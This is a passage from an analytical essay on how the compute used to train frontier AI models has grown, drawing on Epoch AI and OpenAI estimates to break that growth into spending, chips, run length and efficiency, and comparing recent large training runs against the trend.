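The line through all the systems is flatter than the lines for the two shorter periods because those two lines don't meet. The early line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, just after several very large game-playing systems. The later line starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a twentieth as much, because the later sample has twice as many systems and includes many small ones. Both shorter lines are steep, but the line through all the systems also has to fit the drop between them. Quoting only the two steep slopes leaves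 out that drop.

These numbers could reflect either a single trend that slowed after 2017 or a few well-funded projects that rose above an unchanged trend. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second interpretation, partly because a single trend didn't explain what happened after 2017 and partly because the large projects had such unusual budgets. They cite an estimate that AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3.

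AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master also affect the fits to record-setting systems, those that used more compute than any before them. For 2016–2022, the doubling time is 8.5 months with the two systems and 7.5 months without them, though the accompanying text describes the slower rate, 8.5 months, as a doubling in about a year. Removing the two raises the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because later systems that used less compute than AlphaGo Zero now count as records. These nine lie much closer to the fitted line, and R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, rises from 0.66 to 0.93.

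Compute growth among game-playing systems is erratic. The 13 in the dataset have a median doubling time of 4.6 months, but the interval runs from −4.1 to 35.5 months. A negative doubling time means that compute fell over time in some of the resampled datasets. The interval for language systems is much narrower, from 4.1 to 6.2 months.

OpenAI's numbers stayed in use anyway. Belov (2020), speaking for DeepMind at the chip conference Hot Chips, repeated the 300,000-fold increase but gave the period as seven years instead of the original five, which would mean only sixfold growth a year. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser still used the 3.4-month doubling time to project the cost of future training runs.

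### Epoch AI's estimates since 2024

Several of the 2022 paper's researchers continued the work at Epoch AI, which had 333 compute estimates for models released from 2010 to May 2024. The 2022 paper had used 98 for the years since 2010. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended summarizing the growth as 4–5-fold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 to 6.0 months. The fits behind that recommendation span a considerably wider range. The doubling times in the table are calculated from the growth factors.

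| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1-fold (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Top 10 by compute at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3-fold (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Top 10, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | about 2018–May 2024 | 4.2-fold (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Top 10, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | about 2018–May 2024 | 3.3-fold (2.8–4.1) | 7.0 months |
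| Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5-fold (7.4–12.2) | 3.7 months |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0-fold (3.1–7.3) | 5.2 months |

The definition of a frontier model affects the estimated growth rate more than any interval in the table suggests. In 2022 the researchers defined large-scale models by how far they stood above others of the same period. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives growth of 3.7-fold a year since 2010. The new rule, which counts any model among the ten largest at its release, gives 5.3-fold from the same database, and the two 90% intervals don't overlap. Moving the cut-off anywhere from the top five to the top 20 makes little difference, giving between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold.

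Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, even when the AlphaGo systems are excluded. It tried several kinds of trend, including a line that bends without breaking and a pair of lines with a jump between them. With the AlphaGo systems, the recent growth rate is 3.3-fold a year for the bent line and 4.4-fold for the broken one. Without them, the rates are 4.2-fold and 4.8-fold. Reasonable choices about whether to include these two unusual systems and whether to allow a jump can therefore change the doubling time from 7.0 months to 5.3.

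Epoch AI tentatively suggested that growth was faster before the slowdown because early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build. This explanation fits the 12 systems from OpenAI's chart, which show very fast growth before 2018 even without AlphaGo Zero.

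Language models are the only group in the table whose compute grew nearly tenfold a year. They started far behind game-playing and image systems and caught up with the frontier around 2020. After that, the compute of the largest language models grew about fivefold a year. The compute of OpenAI's flagship GPT models grew at a similar rate to the language model group, 10.9-fold a year, but that estimate is based on only five models and has a 90% interval of 4.0 to 62.6. The figure for all of OpenAI's top models is 5.3-fold.

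Growth rates estimated over short periods are very uncertain. Compute for notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024 grew an estimated 4.4-fold a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8. At the low end, compute would double every 21 months, not far from Moore's law, and at the high end every 3.4 months, as OpenAI had found in 2018.

Epoch AI also checked its summary by projecting forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4-fold a year would have produced a model of about 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 5-fold growth would have produced one of 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is between the two, at 2 × 10²⁵. However, GPT-4 was in the data used to calculate the growth rates, which weakens the test. Data from before GPT-3 give growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models, which project to 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023.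 The GPT-4 estimate falls within this range too, but the range is wide enough to include almost any plausible figure.

The current estimate is close to the one from 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Compute for the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold over that time, which would take a little under six years at this rate. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold a year, or a doubling time of 6.0 to 4.6 months. In a related analysis of frontier models, Epoch AI found similar growth rates for the top 5, 10 and 15 models and for start dates from 2017 to 2019. The estimate is less reliable for the most recent part of the period because few compute figures exist for models released after early 2025.

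For the broader group of notable models, the September 2025 update of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth in training compute at 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Some other published rates describe a different quantity. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the website *LessWrong*, gives 3.55-fold a year, but that is growth in the speed of the computers used for training, from the 24,000 chips behind GPT-4 in 2022 to a site planned for 2026. Training compute can grow faster than that if developers also lengthen their training runs.

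### Testing "tenfold a year"

GPT-4 was the largest model with a compute estimate when Bremmer and Suleyman made their claim in August 2023. Compute grew about 43 million-fold in the ten and a half years from AlexNet (4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, September 2012) to GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, March 2023). This is 5.3-fold a year, or a doubling every 5.0 months. The rate matches Epoch AI's fit for the ten largest models, which has an upper limit of 5.7-fold a year.

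AlexNet dates from slightly more than a decade ago, and the result depends on which model the calculation starts from. OpenAI's 2018 analysis includes estimates for several systems from late 2013.

| Starting model | Compute (FLOP) | Growth to GPT-4 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 43 million-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Zeiler and Fergus's image network, November 2013 | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 38 million-fold | 6.5-fold |
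| Word2Vec, October 2013 | under 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | over 510 million-fold | over 8.4-fold |
| DQN, December 2013 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 8.7 billion-fold | 11.9-fold |
| Variational autoencoder, December 2013 | under 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | over 42 billion-fold | over 14-fold |

The five-billion-fold figure probably starts from DQN. Word2Vec, a method for representing words as lists of numbers, and the variational autoencoder, an early design for generating images, were influential for their ideas and needed little compute. But the essay compares the computing power of frontier models with that of "cutting-edge models from a decade ago", so the right starting model from 2013 is Zeiler and Fergus's network, the largest of the four from that year. From that network to GPT-4, compute grew by a factor of less than 50 million.

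Researchers' own summaries can contain the same kind of mismatch. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* reports that training compute has grown ten-billion-fold since 2010 and doubled every five to six months. Twelve years of doubling at that pace would multiply compute by between 17 million and 470 million. The ten-billion-fold figure presumably compares a small system at the start with one of the largest at the end, while the doubling time describes the trend line through the middle of the data.

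Compute did grow tenfold a year, but over a shorter period. The introduction to a Clearer Thinking podcast episode with Hernandez, who worked on OpenAI's analysis, dates this growth to 2012–2017. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, compute grew at most 140-fold in almost five and a half years, or 2.5-fold a year. Using AlphaGo Zero as the dividing point makes the earlier rate too high and the later one too low, but the two periods together cover the decade in question and average about fivefold a year. Language models come closest to supporting the claim, since the interval for their annual growth after June 2017 includes tenfold. But growth in the largest language models had already slowed to about fivefold a year by the time the essay appeared, and for most of the preceding decade they were not the models with the most compute.

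The trillion-fold growth in Suleyman's 2026 essay is better supported. Suleyman starts from 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2010, whereas the line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to all systems from 2010 to 2022 starts at about 10¹⁵. Using the higher starting value lowers the average growth rate to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 from 6.3-fold to 5.4-fold a year. Suleyman's separate figure of fivefold a year since 2020 matches Epoch AI's current estimate.

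## Spending, better chips and longer runs as sources of growth

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This growth is the product of several slower trends, which researchers separate either by the physical factors in a training run or by what the run costs.

### Chips, speed, utilisation and time

The hardware method of estimating training compute can also explain its growth:

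training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × duration

The factors multiply together, so the logarithms of their yearly growth factors add up. Each one's share of the growth is therefore the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the sum of the logarithms. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each factor for 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest at release. The shares below are calculated from its results and add up to 101% because of rounding.

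| Factor | Growth per year | Interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 38% |
| Duration of the run | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 31% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 25% |
| Utilisation | 1.1-fold | 1.0–1.2 | 7% |

The intervals cover 80% of the bootstrap results for the first three factors and 90% for utilisation.

Multiplying the four growth rates gives growth of 4.0-fold a year. A line fitted directly to the training compute of the same group of models gives 4.2-fold, so the four factors explain roughly all of the growth. The two figures differ slightly because developers publish different details for different models, so each trend uses a different subset. For the models with known chip numbers, chip speeds and training durations, Epoch AI multiplied these three values and fitted a line to the results. This gave 4.3-fold, which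 is statistically indistinguishable from the direct estimate.

The number of chips is the largest factor, but it accounts for less than half of the growth. It contributes 48% among models in the top five at release, compared with 40% in the top ten when utilisation is excluded.

Utilisation is the least certain factor, since Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models and left it out of its main analysis. Its small share of the growth may understate its importance. Chips in a larger cluster have to communicate more, so developers had to improve their networks and software to keep utilisation from falling as clusters grew.

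### Spending and computing per dollar

The financial version of the calculation has only two factors:

training compute = spending on the run × computing per dollar

Spending here means the cost of the chip time a training run uses, which is much less than the price of the cluster because the developer can use the cluster again. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assumed that chips lose about 28% of their value in a year as better ones come out. They calculated the cost of each run by adding the value its chips lost during the run to the cost of electricity. On this basis, 90 days of training on new chips costs about 8% of their purchase price. The cluster for GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to buy, but the final training run cost $40 million.

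On average, 44% of the cost of a run went to the AI chips, 29% to the rest of the servers, 17% to the network connecting them and 9% to energy. These figures leave out researchers' pay, which made up 29–49% of the full development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail.

Researchers found that the cost of frontier training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud rental prices instead roughly doubled the cost of each model but gave almost the same growth, 2.5-fold. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, called TPUs, raised the rate to 3.0-fold. Google didn't sell TPUs at the time, so the researchers estimated a price between the cost of making one and the price of a comparable GPU. This low price makes Google's models look cheap. Epoch AI puts Gemini 1.0 Ultra at $30 million, less than GPT-4, although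 Gemini used more than twice as much compute.

Epoch AI's dashboard now gives higher figures, with training costs growing 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the fivefold growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 76% of the growth and better value for 24%. The match is partly luck, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the performance trend in 2023. Epoch AI gives no starting date for the cost trend.

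Spending also accounts for most of the growth in other combinations of published figures. The first row below combines the two dashboard figures. The next two rows compare the cost trends since 2016 with the 4.2-fold annual growth in compute since 2018. The last row compares GPT-3 with Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

| Basis | Growth in spending per year | Growth in compute per year | Share due to spending |
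|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard, November 2026 | 3.5-fold | 5.2-fold | 76% |
| Cottier and colleagues, all models | 2.4-fold | 4.2-fold | 61% |
| Cottier and colleagues, without TPUs | 3.0-fold | 4.2-fold | 77% |
| GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 2.9-fold | 4.2-fold | 75% |

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 cost $2 million to train and Grok 4 $500 million, both in 2023 dollars. Spending rose 250-fold in five years while compute rose about 1,600-fold, so computing per dollar rose 6.5-fold. Because Epoch AI rounds the cost of GPT-3 to the nearest million, the share of compute growth due to spending could be from 72% to 79%.

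The earliest cost estimates are less certain. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero as having cost $600,000 and used 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* had cited a cost of $35 million, and OpenAI had estimated about 200 times as much compute as Epoch AI now lists. If the new entry is too low, it exaggerates how fast costs have risen since 2016.

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, total spending on computing is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But these totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't directly measure how fast spending on each training run is growing.

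Most of the growth in training compute comes from developers buying more chips for each run and running them for longer. Chips themselves improve far more slowly. At the dashboard rates, six years of improvement in chip performance per dollar would multiply training compute by 11 on a fixed budget. Six years of rising budgets would multiply it by about 1,800, even if chips did not improve. Measured by logarithmic growth rates, fivefold growth in training compute is four times as fast as the improvement in chip performance per dollar.

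The comparison covers only hardware. Algorithms improve faster than chips, by about threefold a year on Epoch AI's estimate, but a count of FLOP leaves out that progress. The growth of training compute is therefore an incomplete measure of AI's "rate of improvement", and it mostly reflects increased spending.

### How chips' performance per dollar is measured

The figure of 1.49-fold a year is based on the chips buyers bought, not the best chip on the market. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divides it by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sell in larger numbers count for more. The data cover 24 types of chip from 2023 to 2025.

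Epoch AI compares chips that use different number formats by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each number. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so its score stays about the same when a developer switches to the shorter format.

Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. The averages below are calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly figures, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100.

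| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2024, second | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024, fourth | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025, second | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025, fourth | 2.32 | 79% |

Average performance per dollar can rise quickly only when buyers move to a new generation of chips, because a given chip's speed is fixed and its price changes little while it is on sale. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. In 2023 and early 2024, most spending went to the H100 and its close relative, the H200. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market that offered about a third as much performance per dollar, also held the average down.

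The trend is sensitive to method because it is fitted to only three years of data, with one change of generation in the middle. The 90% interval runs from 36% to 66% a year. Dividing the last quarter by the first gives only 40% a year, because the average dipped in 2023 and most of the rise came late. But a longer comparison supports the 49% figure. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful. It is therefore 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of roughly 50% a year over nine years.

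Performance per dollar also depends on profit margins. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but it prices Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. Partly for this reason, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip bought at the end of 2025. If Nvidia halved its prices, measured performance per dollar would jump even though no chip had become faster.

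Older series are narrower. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses purchase prices and peak speeds for 32-bit arithmetic, which modern training mostly avoids, and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Cottier and colleagues used a rate of 1.38-fold a year, also based on 32-bit speeds. If that rate replaced 1.49-fold, 3.5-fold spending growth would account for 80% of the total.

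### Faster chips and shorter numbers

According to Epoch AI, the speed of AI chips at a fixed precision of 16 bits has grown 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Growth at 32 bits has been similar. Manufacturers achieved this mainly by fitting more transistors on a chip and designing chips specifically for AI.

A second gain came from using numbers with fewer bits together with tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Epoch AI finds that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is on average about 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit arithmetic about 13 times as fast. It credits these formats with roughly half of the improvement in chip performance since their introduction.

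Nvidia's P100 chip from 2016 reached 9.3 teraFLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. Its H100 from 2022 reaches 67 teraFLOP/s in the same format, 7 times as fast, and about 990 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores, 106 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to 16-bit numbers and tensor cores accounts for 58% of the 106-fold gain.

Speed gains from using shorter numbers are hard to repeat, because developers can halve a number's length only a few times and each step keeps less information. Cottier and colleagues call such gains "one-time improvements". The models in Epoch AI's decomposition had probably made the largest switch already, since the speed of their chips grew 1.41-fold per year after 2018, only slightly more than the 1.36-fold at fixed precision. When Epoch AI starts the analysis in 2017, the year Nvidia released its first chip with tensor cores, growth in speed rises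 to 1.6-fold per year.

Some of the latest gain in performance per dollar may also depend on the number format. Epoch AI lists the same 16-bit speed for the GB200 and the GB300, yet the GB300 scores about a third higher per dollar. The difference probably comes from the GB300's speed with 4-bit numbers, which would help only training runs that use them.

### How long a training run can usefully last

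Developers have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI found that training runs for the largest language models have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. That estimate is based on 38 models that were among the five largest at release. A higher estimate, 1.53-fold a year since 2018, includes other kinds of model and covers those among the ten largest. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

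Unlike budgets or chip speeds, duration has a limit that comes from the progress of the rest of the field. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagined a developer who has a fixed sum of money and must finish a model by a deadline T. If the developer buys chips and starts training at time S, then

computing per dollar = H(S) × (T − S)

where H(S) is the performance per dollar of the chips on sale at time S. Starting later buys better chips but leaves less time to use them. Suppose H grows at a logarithmic rate g per year. Delaying by a week then improves the chips by g/52, as a fraction, and shortens the run by one week. The delay is worthwhile if the improvement is larger than the fraction of the running time that it costs. The two are equal when the run lasts 1/g years, so any longer run would have done more computing for the same money if it had started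 later.

With chip performance per dollar doubling every 2.46 years, the estimate available in 2022, g is 0.281 and the limit is about 3.6 years. No developer comes close to that. But better algorithms shorten it a great deal, because a developer usually has to choose its methods at the start, and a rival that starts later can use newer ones. The rates of improvement simply add up:

longest useful run = 1 / (g for chips + g for algorithms)

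Rising budgets can also shorten the limit, because a developer that waits will have more money to spend. The size of this effect depends on whether the developer can add new chips to a run already under way. The estimates below are from 2022, except for one case that the researchers added in May 2026.

| What improves as the developer waits | Chips added during the run? | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|
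| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips and budget | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | No | 6.5 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | Yes | 10.2 months |

Epoch AI's current limit of about nine months comes from the version with chips and algorithms, using newer estimates of both rates. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so the limit is 1 / (1.10 + 0.30) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Algorithms contribute nearly four-fifths of the sum in the denominator, and their rate is also the less certain of the two, with an interval from twofold to sixfold a year. Using 1.49-fold for chips would shorten the limit by only about half a month.

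If run lengths keep growing 1.4-fold a year, they will reach the limit in May 2027. The interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029, so the largest runs may have reached the limit already.

The limit could also be shorter than nine months. Epoch AI leaves out rising budgets because it thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips during a run. Adding chips this way removes the effect of budgets if only chips improve, as the fourth row of the table shows, but not if algorithms improve too. When budgets grow quickly, most of the chips arrive late in the run, so a rival that starts later misses little computing and can use better algorithms throughout its run. The formula that Sevilla and colleagues added in 2026 gives a limit of about 6.4 months with the newer rates for chips and algorithms and 3.5-fold growth in spending.

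The model's fixed deadline is a weakness, because developers can usually delay a release. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many developers start runs at different times, and that at any moment the one whose run is closest to the best length will have the model trained with the most compute. This holds if developers compete mainly on compute and have similar budgets. The result depends more on the assumption that methods stay fixed during a run. A developer that could adopt new algorithms mid-run as easily as new chips would lose much less by starting early.

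Developers have other reasons to favour shorter runs. Progress is unpredictable, so tying up money in one long project is risky. Developers who rent chips can wait until near the deadline and then use many at once. Longer runs also leave more time for things to go wrong. When Meta trained its model OPT on 128 servers, hardware failures interrupted training at least every day or two.

Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute will require fivefold annual growth in the computing capacity used for each run. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. If runs use a constant share of the largest site's capacity and their duration grows 1.4-fold a year, training compute would grow 4.6-fold a year, not far below the recent trend. Without longer runs,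 it would grow 3.3-fold a year, unless developers build sites faster or spread each run across several sites.

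## Whether the largest training runs have kept pace since GPT-4

Training GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest training runs had then grown fivefold a year, they would have reached about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025 and about 9 × 10²⁷ by December 2026. The largest run of mid-2025 was within a factor of two or three of the July 2025 figure. Only partial information is public about later models, and it suggests slower growth.

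### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

All the estimates below come from Epoch AI, which published the one for Grok 4 later than the others. The last two columns compare each estimate with the amount that fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 would give.

| Model | Release | Estimate (FLOP) | Trend from GPT-4 (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
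| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 9.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 |

Grok 3 was exactly on the trend. Training compute grew 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, just below the 4- to 6-fold range that Epoch AI gives for frontier language models since 2020.

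GPT-4 is a fair starting point. It held the record at release, as Grok 3 and Grok 4 did, and unlike AlphaGo Zero it was not far above the models around it. If anything, it makes the test slightly too easy, because GPT-4 was about a quarter below a fivefold trend from GPT-3. Starting from GPT-3 would raise the prediction for July 2025 to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4 depends on leaked information, but it is plausible. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the leak described about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then require a utilisation of 33%.

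The record for training compute rises in jumps, so the date of the comparison matters more than the starting point. No model with a numerical compute estimate passed Gemini 1.0 Ultra until Grok 3, 14 months later. In January 2025 the record was a factor of eight below the trend, but a month later the gap had closed. Release delays also blur the comparison. GPT-4.5 probably finished its main training run in September 2024 and came out five months later, and at fivefold annual growth, the trend doubles in that time.

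Two of the estimates in the table need correcting. The GPT-4.5 estimate is probably too low. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI wrote that it had better evidence about the model's chips and training time than about its FLOP. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that is 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The midpoint, about 2.6 × 10²⁶, is four times the figure in the table and a little over half the trend value.

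The figure for Grok 4 may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, but warns that this estimate is based largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that many hours using 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would have had to run at 57% of their peak speed, above the usual 30–50%. At 40%, the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than the estimate for Grok 3. Chips also usually run further below their peak during reinforcement learning, and Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that, according to xAI, Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for that stage as Grok 3.

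The models trained with the most compute were also not clearly the best. Bremmer and Suleyman had written about the "most powerful" models, which could mean those with the most compute or those that performed best. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most of the best-performing models of the previous two and a half years, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Even threefold growth over that period would be only 1.6-fold a year, or a doubling every 19 months, which is barely faster than Moore's law.

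### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each whole-numbered GPT up to GPT-4 used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. Another 100-fold increase would have put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, although the exact amounts are uncertain.

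The main reason was that post-training had become a way to improve a model with much less additional compute. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Tripling the compute for post-training then helped at least as much as tripling it for pretraining, and it added far less to the total because post-training started from such a small base. For a model with 100 units of pretraining compute and one of post-training, tripling the pretraining raises the total from 101 units to 301, while tripling the post-training raises it to 103.

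Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let developers cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, the cost of pretraining a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model because the model has to generate its own attempts at each task. It also needs high-quality training tasks, which people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI isn't sure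 how much that mattered.

Chips were also scarce. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI would probably have had to commit about half its chips to one run for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible" when it also needed them for experiments and answering users.

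Labs can scale up post-training with little extra compute only temporarily, while it is still a small part of the run. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, post-training compute grows as fast as tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months. At that point, tripling post-training compute would double the total for the run. Epoch AI therefore expected this growth to last not much more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

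### Whether pretraining had stopped paying

Many people took the same events as a sign that scaling had ended. Press reports in late 2024 said that larger pretraining runs were no longer bringing sufficient returns, and the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm them. You said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. Grok 4 didn't seem markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite its larger training run.

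These comparisons are weak evidence about pretraining because the models also differed in their data, algorithms and post-training. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result with money because better algorithms are harder to find. If so, Grok 4 shows that compute can't fully replace good methods, but not whether more pretraining helps when the methods stay the same.

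GPT-4.5, which had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, scored about as well on benchmarks as that compute predicted, or better, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* by the blogger tmychow. The post estimated how scores rise with pretraining compute from eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Meta had released them within eight months, so differences in method should be small. The result is evidence against a sudden collapse in returns. It is weaker evidence that returns were undiminished, because GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4 and better algorithms should have raised its scores even with no extra compute.

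Others thought pretraining had only paused. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that it was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up", meaning that larger runs would become attractive again once the easy gains from reasoning methods ran out. Rohan Pandey, another former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that the data centres for a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's were still under construction. You expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

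According to You, matching the earlier pace by releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, the same rate as in the 2023 claim. He called that unrealistic. Releasing one every three years would require roughly fivefold annual growth, which he thought might be feasible but still ambitious.

### The largest runs of 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run so far. Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5 was therefore right. The run took place at one of the data centres that Pandey had said would make larger runs possible.

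OpenAI gave the run's size in chips rather than FLOP, but the chip count is enough for a rough estimate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. If 100,000 of them each had the 2,250 teraFLOP/s of a B200 and ran at 40% utilisation, they would perform 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and 1.4 × 10²⁷ in 180. If the run used 8-bit numbers throughout and gained the 1.6-fold speed-up that Nvidia measured on the H100, these totals would rise to 1.1 × 10²⁷ and 2.2 × 10²⁷.

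Continuing the trend from GPT-4 would give 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026, three to eight times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. On these assumptions, training compute grew 2.7-fold to 3.8-fold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, doubling every six to eight months. That is still about three to four times as fast as Moore's law. OpenAI may have used considerably more than 100,000 chips, but matching the trend in 180 days of 16-bit training would have taken about 420,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there were plans to bring 400,000 online for what comes next.

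The only compute estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, is a guess. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of the model's unusually large gain in capability, speculates from Anthropic's overall supply of chips that training used around 10²⁷ FLOP. The analysis calls this roughly what the long-run trend would predict, but fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 would give three times as much, 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the guess is right, compute grew 3.5-fold a year between the two models.

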